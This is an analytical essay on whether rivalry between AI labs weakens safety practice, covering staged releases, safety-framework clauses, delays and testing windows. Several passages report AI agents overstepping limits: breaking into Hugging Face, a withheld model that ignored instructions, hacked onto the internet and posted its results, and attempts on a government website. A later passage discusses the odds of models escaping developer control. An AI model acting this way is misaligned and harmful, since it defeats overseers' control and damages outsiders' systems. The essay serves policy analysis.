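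Amodei faced a similar choice in February 2025, when safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. He gave the staff time to test the model, and Anthropic released it after they concluded, almost a week later, that it was less capable than they had feared. The episode is weak evidence against the idea that trailing labs cut corners. Anthropic ran the tests despite being well behind OpenAI, but the delay was short and Amodei is himself a source for the story.

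Anthropic made a larger staged release with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected partners to look for software weaknesses before attackers had it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox this way, about ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-stage network intrusion. The public waited nine weeks for Fable 5.

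Amodei has since listed the delay of Mythos among the decisions that show Anthropic's commitment to its mission. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, "including in ways not obvious to the public". If he is right, even a costly delay that a lab attributes to safety may partly have another cause.

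### What a head start is worth

*The Oracle's Gambit* models the choice behind a programme like Glasswing. A lab has a new AI model that can both repair and attack software. The lab can release the model to everyone immediately, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders immediately and to attackers some weeks later. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, and they can also work backwards from a patch once it is out.

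Each step succeeds with some probability per week, which depends on the AI model in use. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping takes one week. An attacker with Mythos Preview is therefore ready after an average of

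1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks,

and a defender with the same model ships a patch after

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.

If the attacker and defender have equal access, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the patch. An attacker who has only Opus 4.6, with rates of 0.22 for finding a flaw and 0.14 for writing an exploit, needs about 11.7 weeks, so the defender usually releases the patch first.

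Landolt and colleagues conclude that giving everyone a better model helps defenders little. In their simulation, when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' total losses barely change. Defenders gain when their model is better than the attackers'. With two flaws to fix, the best head start for defenders using Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which brings the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

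The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare u minus a cost c for each of the W weeks in which attackers must wait:

U = u − cW.

A lab gains by staging a release when the new model is a big advance and the lab loses little by waiting. As its loss per week of delay, c, rises, the best delay gets shorter in steps, until an immediate release is better. The paper sets c at 0.05, so the lab loses 1.2 from a 24-week delay, which improves defenders' welfare by 3.48. A lab that gave defenders' welfare a third of the weight the paper does would value that improvement at 1.16, less than the 1.2 it would lose by waiting, though a shorter delay might still be worthwhile.

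No public data show the true cost, so Landolt and colleagues chose a value that puts the best delay between zero and the maximum. The weekly rates are also estimates, generated by five expert personas that all ran on one language model, GPT-5.1. When the researchers varied the rates at random, giving defenders a head start was best in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the model. For Mythos Preview, some head start remained best at every cost they tested. The finding that a head start is best is therefore more reliable than the figure of 24 weeks, which they don't present as precise.

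In the paper, "leader" means only that the lab moves before the attackers and defenders do. The paper leaves competition between labs for future work. A close rival would raise the cost of each week's delay, because customers could buy from it instead. It would also shorten the head start, because attackers could use the rival's model as soon as it went on sale. If a rival released an equally capable model without restrictions after eight weeks, the remaining 16 weeks of a 24-week delay would add little protection. Even a lab that cared only about defenders would therefore have less reason to wait in a close race than if it had a comfortable lead.

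### Restrictions from Washington

In the summer of 2026, the US government made some of these decisions for the labs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. After officials decided that GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, OpenAI delayed its full release and divided access into tiers. Nolan writes that the government forced OpenAI to do this, while Hiscott and colleagues say it asked. The difference may have been small in practice, since OpenAI had just seen Anthropic suspend its models.

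A count of cautious releases should leave out both cases. They also make competitive closeness harder to measure, because Epoch's index doesn't change when a model goes off sale. Customers couldn't buy Fable 5 during the suspension, so OpenAI faced less competition than the scores imply.

### OpenAI's autumn releases

OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations for only a few days, too short to learn much from their experience. Its restrictions on the model's cyber functions are better evidence of care. Google also limited early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which could reflect caution or a shortage of chips.

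On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic was close behind and had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. Under the simplest version of the argument that close rivals cut safety work, OpenAI would have gone ahead with the release.

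But releasing the model might have hurt OpenAI too. The company had spent the summer explaining how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On the day of the halt, Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, but said the tactics resembled earlier activity by the company's agents. Another accident with a model that OpenAI's own researchers had warned about would have been hard to defend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the halt, by which time Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, so OpenAI lost several weeks of sales but remained competitive.

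### Anthropic's decisions of 30 November

Amodei announced three restrictions in his second essay on pacing. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models. It also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping with research on future models, except safety work, for 14 days.

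Amodei said no particular incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Meanwhile, it is moving technical staff to security and alignment work, Scripps News reported. It is also setting up computing systems that better protect against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The pause on releases will last until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan.

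These steps are much more limited than a halt to AI development. In the essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI paused after an accident, the Hugging Face breach, whereas Anthropic presented its delay as preparation for a more capable model.

Amodei calls the delay large because leads are usually short. ABC News reported that he thinks one American lab seldom leads another by more than a few months, and that Chinese models seldom trail by more than six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, the delay would use up nearly half of a typical lead over another American lab. It would use up between 12% and 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over China. Anthropic was level with OpenAI, so it had no such lead to use up. Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models since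 mid-October. The latest, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

OpenAI did not match the delay. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called on 22 November for "common limits" across the industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well labs understand their models' behaviour. OpenAI also told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), Freedom Bunker's summary of the Axios report. That statement does not commit OpenAI to slowing down, and limits shared by every lab would not make it fall behind Anthropic.

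Anthropic's restrictions may cost it less than they appear to. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so the pause loses it no sales until another model is ready. A pause on general release could also let it keep selling to selected partners. The pause lasts until a condition is met rather than until a set date, and Anthropic itself judges when that happens.

Anthropic warned about safety measures in its prospectus, which confirms that it saw delay as a financial risk. But companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the warning doesn't show how much a delay would cost. Given the index funds' purchases, the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement doesn't show this either.

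The 14-day wait is a substantial delay because Anthropic now trains models so quickly. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. At that rate of about one model every five or six weeks, a 14-day wait would take up at least a third of the time each model spends as Anthropic's newest. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Under that rule, at Anthropic's recent pace, a newer model would usually finish training before the previous one was allowed to assist researchers.

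### Withheld from the public but used inside the lab

Unless a rule prevents it, a lab can withhold a model from every customer and still use it to build the next one. The lab gives up revenue but may develop new models faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell from this alone whether a lab is withholding a model out of caution or to get ahead of its competitors.

Keeping a model inside the lab doesn't remove its dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that tests before release suit products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, whereas an AI model can harm outsiders while only its maker is using it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it had withdrawn another unreleased model, which had ignored instructions to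 keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such accidents to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Nolan reports that after the breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had become much more careful with the prototype, but its place on the four-step scale did not change because it was withheld both before and after the breach. A record of withheld models should therefore also show whether staff can use them, and for what purposes.

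More than two dozen people familiar with the labs' internal debates told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models far more capable than any they have sold. Staff disagree over whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence of what hidden models contribute. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Such self-reports are hard to interpret, and the company's overall progress has sped up far less. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models have improved 1.9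 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The acceleration is harder to see in released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at these could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and has since risen at its old pace. Recent internal models' scores don't fit that account, and including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Other methods give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 if it includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

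Outsiders can estimate the gap between what Anthropic had and what it sold to everyone in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates, from reading a graph by eye, that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's own index and Mythos Preview about 161. The selected partners therefore had a model about 8 points better than the one on general sale, a gain that had previously taken Anthropic roughly six months.

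In a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Brinton estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models at about 5 index points. That is plausible. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before the acceleration, so at 1.9 times that rate, 5 points are about two months of progress. A lab that tested and used its best model for two months before releasing it would have about that gap without deliberately hoarding anything. The estimate could soon be outdated, since Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after METR's report. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish promised an analysis by Anthropic of its own progress, which may give outsiders better numbers.

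Anthropic's index and Epoch's use different scales, but a hidden gap of 5 points would probably exceed the 3-point limit for parity between labs. Two labs that look level based on their released models could be months apart if one holds back its best model for longer. Each lab knows only its own unreleased models, so both could believe they were ahead. If falling behind makes labs careless, that mistake would make both more careful.

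## Company rules that tie safeguards to rivals

Release dates and testing windows seldom show why a lab acted as it did, so outsiders have to infer from the timing whether a rival influenced it. Some labs give more direct evidence in their safety frameworks, where they say in advance that a rival's conduct or position may lead them to weaken their safeguards, or to go ahead when they would otherwise have stopped.

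*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, examined thirteen frameworks for such rules. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. The nuclear and transport industries also use the concept, and Williams and colleagues consider it sensible in general but find it unusual to use a competitor as the baseline. An aviation company, for example, could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

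### The clauses and their history

| Lab and date | What can loosen the lab's rules | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless developer likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | "Extreme emergency" only, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A developer that passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
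| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations not adopting similar protocols | None in the sentence itself |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | Tools or models that already give similar help | Affects whether a model counts as dangerous |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards | Several conditions, including a public announcement |
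| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar capability with weaker security | Covers security levels |

The first exception in Anthropic's policy was too narrow for ordinary competition to trigger. A year later, the exception applied if another developer lacked equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic kept this broader version when it revised the policy in May 2025.

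OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no clause tying its safeguards to those of rivals. In April 2025 it added one that lets it relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

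OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far standards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 10 and a rival's have 4. OpenAI could go down to 5, but a rival with the same clause couldn't then cut its own further, because they would already be weaker than OpenAI's. The two labs therefore couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The requirement gives no protection if the rival has no such clause and keeps cutting for its own reasons. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such minimum.

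In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September, but the new version still allowed Google to lower a model's security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. It also still described Google's security recommendations as effective only if the entire field applied them.

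The other three companies make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous at all. Meta counts a model as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. If a rival already sold an equally capable one, Meta could argue that its own made no difference. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test. Amazon compares its models with public research and "existing tools", which may or may not include other companies' models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had expressly tied their safeguards to rivals' weaker ones.

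None of these clauses depends on how close the race is. OpenAI's applies if a rival's model has reached a given level of danger without comparable safeguards, whether that rival is two points behind on the Epoch index or ten. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are only months behind the best closed ones, so a lab whose newest models were comfortably ahead could still have grounds to relax its safeguards against an older danger. The dates of the clauses show no clear connection with closeness either. OpenAI added its clause when the labs were near parity, but Anthropic broadened its own in October 2024, when OpenAI was well ahead.

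### Anthropic's lead condition

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with commitments that depend on its competitors, including how close they are.

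The first commitment applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A model is highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

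Without a significant lead, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, it will delay until it can match or exceed those competitors' precautions. If Anthropic has no such lead and even one competitor is careless, or too secretive for anyone to tell, it has not promised to delay, though it may still choose to.

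The policy does not quantify a "significant" lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead, counts any lead over two months as significant, and needs six months of safety work. It would have to wait two months, until its lead had shrunk to two months, and could then go ahead with four months of that work undone. With a six-month lead, it would have to wait four months. Leads among American labs are usually short, so the promise would seldom require a long delay.

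Armstrong and colleagues' race model also predicts that a leader takes more precautions when its lead is longer. But in their model tied teams take none, whereas Anthropic expects to carry out some plans whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its current protections against its models helping with biological weapons. Its promise to match careful competitors is closer to the restraint between level firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The motives may also differ. The leader in the race model gives up safety to protect its prize, while Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Either motive could produce the same rule, so readers can't tell from the text which one led to it.

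The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The promise to delay is weaker than that summary suggests, because it can lapse before any competitor has released anything. It holds only while Anthropic has clear evidence that it will be without a comparable competitor for a while, and such evidence is hard to get when labs can't see one another's unreleased models. But Anthropic did not commit to continuing development if the promise lapses.

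Under a third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it greatly reduces risk and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This puts part of Amodei's "race to the top" in writing, though only for safeguards that meet the cost condition.

### How much the old promise was worth

Critics and defenders of version 3.0 disagree about how firm the earlier promise was. One of the people behind the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the release, that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. The post also concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post argued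 that the old version never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought it was a good idea.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old commitment. But he thinks the company still broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes later agreements between labs, and between labs and governments, harder to reach. This matters because Anthropic's second commitment works only if labs believe one another's assurances. In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

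If the critics are right that the old promise was never firm, the rewrite changed the wording of the promise more than Anthropic's likely conduct. The rewrite is still evidence of a link between rivalry and caution, because Anthropic cited its competitors' behaviour as the reason for it.

### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by July 2026 without changing the lead condition. In April, it added that it may also pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It described this as a clarification. In version 3.4, from July, it revised the threshold for automated research, which the definition of "highly capable" depends on. Under the revised threshold, a constant or slowing overall rate of progress does not qualify, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI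 tools.

Such definitions matter because the promises to delay cover only highly capable models. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, which suggests that the threshold may be near. But METR's baseline was Anthropic's own earlier pace, while the policy's baseline is AI progress from 2018 to 2024.

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was already tightening its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach and the finding that Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. One aim was for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting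 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

OpenAI accepted a 20% overhead when Anthropic was a close competitor, even though a marginal-risk clause could spare a lab that kind of handicap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers sandboxes, monitoring and protection against misuse. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November, so the April 2025 clause still seems to be in force. The rewrite will show whether OpenAI wants to keep it.

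### Does one lab's restraint make a difference?

The labs have offered two justifications for tying their rules to rivals. Anthropic's 2024 clause and OpenAI's clause both rest on the claim that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy adds that a careful lab that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Williams and colleagues suspect that labs are also motivated by the time and money a less careful competitor saves on safeguards, though no framework mentions this.

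To rely on the first justification, a lab must establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each, and the errors are independent, it has a 51% chance of being right about all three.

Judging a rival's capability is difficult because labs struggle to judge even their own models. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. It explained that this takes longer to determine as models approach the capability threshold for those protections. For a rival's model, a lab may have to rely on published claims, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

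Safeguards are even harder to compare. Rivals keep some of them secret, and others leave no visible trace in a model's answers. Two labs can get the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues found no sign that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so companies would struggle to rank a rival's. A lab under competitive pressure also has a motive to overestimate a rival's capability and underestimate the rival's safeguards, because either error would give the lab an excuse to relax its own.

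Whether the total risk would stay the same depends on the kind of harm. The labs' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger. This holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. But a terrorist might know only the more famous model, or lack the hardware to run an open-weight one. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful together than either is alone.

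### Harm that grows with the number of users

The argument mostly fails for accidents, such as bad medical advice or a chatbot that worsens a user's mental illness. These harms happen to ordinary users, so they increase as more people use a poorly protected model.

Suppose a careful lab has 100 million users and its model causes one serious accident a year per million users. A careless rival has 50 million users and its model causes five per million. The first lab's model causes 100 accidents a year and the second's causes 250, for a total of 350. If the careful lab lowers its safeguards to its rival's level, its model causes 500 accidents and the total rises to 750. The rival's weaker safeguards don't protect the careful lab's users.

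Keeping the safeguards would lead to fewer accidents than dropping them unless all 100 million of the careful lab's users left for the rival. The lab might argue that keeping its safeguards would drive customers to the rival, where they would be less protected. But each million users who left would add four accidents, so if 20 million left, the total would be 430, compared with 750 if the lab dropped its safeguards.

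A second unsafe model also increases the risk that a developer will lose control of a model. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The danger would be greater still if escaped models could help each other. A lab can therefore plausibly argue that its own restraint makes little difference only when the danger is misuse. OpenAI's clause refers to the overall risk of severe harm, so it should not excuse weaker protection against accidents of that severity.

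Small increases can also add up. If six labs in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk, the total rises by 34%, though every lab could call its own contribution small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly warns that comparisons with competitors could weaken standards across labs.

These objections apply less to Anthropic's second justification, because it concerns who leads AI development, not how well a finished product protects its users. This justification depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic is poorly placed to judge that impartially, and nobody can check it by comparing safeguards. Even if Anthropic is right, the argument supports continuing to develop models but doesn't justify selling them with weaker protections.

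### The record of clauses invoked

No lab seems to have publicly invoked a marginal-risk clause. OpenAI's rule requires it to announce any change it makes under the clause, so its silence suggests it has made none, if it follows its own rule. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". Google's passages don't require it to announce anything, so it could have used its clause without the public knowing.

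A lab has reasons to avoid invoking a clause openly. Williams and colleagues point out that a company may be easier to sue if it recognises a risk, adopts a safeguard and later weakens it because of a competitor. Customers and the public might also lose trust. The lab may not need the clause, since many frameworks use noncommittal wording such as "may consider" for major decisions like a pause. It can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026, instead of using an exception in the old one.

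Astra's release in September 2026 barely tested such rules. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic was close behind, but it restricted its strongest cyber model to vetted customers, so OpenAI could hardly have claimed that Anthropic lacked comparable protection. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if a rival had released such a model to everyone.

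Anthropic's policy should create a public record if the company relies on its competitors' behaviour in future. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its models with others' while it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. However, Anthropic can redact parts of the public version.

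Labs can act more cautiously than their rules require. Anthropic's November 2026 delay came when it was level with OpenAI and had no significant lead to trigger its promise. Amodei also disclosed in his essay that Anthropic had delayed the full internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

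## Whether testing time falls when the lead is contested

Outside testing time is the only proxy with day counts for several releases by the same lab. If close rivals make labs less careful, OpenAI should have given testers fewer days when another lab held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index than when OpenAI had held it for months. Across six OpenAI releases from September 2024 to April 2026, testers had an average of 11.7 days when another lab led and 12 days when OpenAI did. Other reasonable ways of counting enlarge or reverse this tiny difference.

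### Six OpenAI releases

In the table, a launch is contested if another lab held the record just before it, and secure if OpenAI had held the record for more than 60 days. The leaders and gaps come from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, and the gaps compare American labs only. The testing windows are METR's, except for GPT-5.5, for which only SecureBio's is public.

| Release | Window in days | Record holder before launch | Days held | Gap between top two American labs when testing began | Group |
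|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 6 | Anthropic | 84 | 1.0 | Contested |
| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | 7 | OpenAI | 168 | 6.5 | Secure |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | 15 | Google DeepMind | 16 | 0.9 or 2.0 | Contested |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 21 | OpenAI | 113 | 0.6 | Secure |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | 14 | Google DeepMind | 1 | 3.4 | Contested |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 8 | OpenAI | 133 | 3.6 | Secure |

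Testing time averaged 11.7 days when the lead was contested [(6 + 15 + 14)/3] and 12 days when it was secure [(7 + 21 + 8)/3].

Any threshold up to 112 days gives the same groups as the 60-day one. OpenAI's lead before GPT-5.5 is shorter in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's scores, where Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 February 2026, although OpenAI released a slightly better model the same day. By that count, OpenAI had led for 77 days when GPT-5.5 came out, which is still above the 60-day threshold, but for only 56 days when SecureBio began its tests.

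The comparison leaves out later releases because no day counts seem to be public for GPT-5.6 Sol or either of the Astra models OpenAI released. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would both have been in the contested group, since Anthropic held the record when each came out.

### Different ways to count the days

Even the difference of a third of a day comes from inconsistent counting. METR's six days with o1-preview, from 3 to 9 September, leave out the first day, while SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, include the first and last days. The two means are both exactly 12 days if each count includes the first and last days, and both 11.7 if each leaves out the first. In working days, using the lower estimates for o3 and GPT-5, both means are 8.7.

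The window for o1-preview is also too short for a fair comparison. OpenAI's o1 system card (2024) reports that METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and the later o1-preview on 3 September, and finished testing all three on 9 September. METR had 14 days with the first, 12 with the second and 6 with the third. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* and OpenAI's card for o3 show that METR's windows for those models were also for earlier checkpoints, so the comparable figure for o1-preview is 14 days. Using that figure raises the mean window under a contested lead to 14.3 days, above the mean under a secure lead.

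The next table shows how changing one choice at a time affects the means. In the last row, "contested" means the top two American labs were within three index points of each other.

| Choice | Contested mean | Secure mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows as first listed | 11.7 | 12.0 | 0.3 shorter |
| First and last days both counted | 12.0 | 12.0 | None |
| o1 counted from its first checkpoint | 14.3 | 12.0 | 2.3 longer |
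| METR's three weeks for o3, not OpenAI's 15 days | 13.7 | 12.0 | 1.7 longer |
| SecureBio's window left out | 11.7 | 14.0 | 2.3 shorter |
| GPT-4.5 left out | 11.7 | 14.5 | 2.8 shorter |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max grouped by the start of testing | 10.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 shorter |
| All six grouped by the three-point rule at the start of testing | 14.0 | 9.7 | 4.3 longer |

There are good reasons for each choice. SecureBio's eight days of ready-made biology tests are hard to compare with METR's time on long software tasks. GPT-4.5 is a doubtful case because OpenAI wrote that it was "not a frontier model", and it scored five index points below o1. A lab might reasonably spend less time testing such a model, however far ahead the lab was.

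Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by combining these choices. Counting o1 from its first checkpoint and using METR's three weeks for o3 makes contested windows 4.3 days longer than secure ones (16.3 days against 12). Leaving out both SecureBio's window and GPT-4.5 makes contested windows 9.3 days shorter, but leaves GPT-5 as the only secure release.

How long a lab waits between testing and launch also matters, because it needs time to act on the findings. Among the contested releases, METR finished testing o1 three days before launch and gave preliminary findings on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before. Among the secure releases, METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before launch, and SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 two weeks before. But OpenAI left almost no time after the tests of GPT-4.5, also a secure release, because METR received its checkpoint a week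 before launch and had it for seven days. On average, OpenAI had four days after testing contested releases and 6.7 days after testing secure ones. This fits the view that labs cut safety work when rivals are close, but the contested average leaves out o3, because the date METR finished testing it isn't public. If METR finished 12 days before launch, the averages would be equal.

Human red teaming seems to show the opposite. Red teamers worked on GPT-4o for about ten weeks before its launch, beginning just after Anthropic had taken the record. They started on the o1 models in early August 2024, five or six weeks before launch, while Anthropic again held the record. OpenAI had led for more than five months by the time of GPT-4.5, and it reused test questions from earlier red teaming instead of commissioning new human attacks, explaining that recent models still failed many of those questions.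 Its low opinion of GPT-4.5's capabilities may also have influenced the decision.

### Who was ahead when testing began

A lab usually arranges outside tests before launch day, so its competitive position when testing began may matter more than its position at launch. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025, according to miclchen. OpenAI had then held the record for 202 days, and Google didn't take it for another two weeks. Unless OpenAI expected Gemini 3 Pro and hurried in response, this release belongs in the secure group, and the two group means are then 10.5 and 12.5 days.

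o3 may belong there too. If METR's three weeks of work ended by launch day, it had started by 26 March 2025. Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public the day before, but Epoch dates the model to 31 March. On Epoch's date, OpenAI still held the record when METR began, and o1-preview is the only contested release left, with six days against a mean of 13 for the other five.

These versions suit the view that falling behind matters more than being close, because they separate releases by whether OpenAI was behind. They are a poor test of closeness, since a lab can hold the record for months with a rival just behind it. OpenAI was in that position before GPT-5. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, the day after xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's best model. OpenAI may have arranged the tests before it knew how good Grok 4 was, but Google was already less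 than two points behind. GPT-5 still got the longest testing window of the six.

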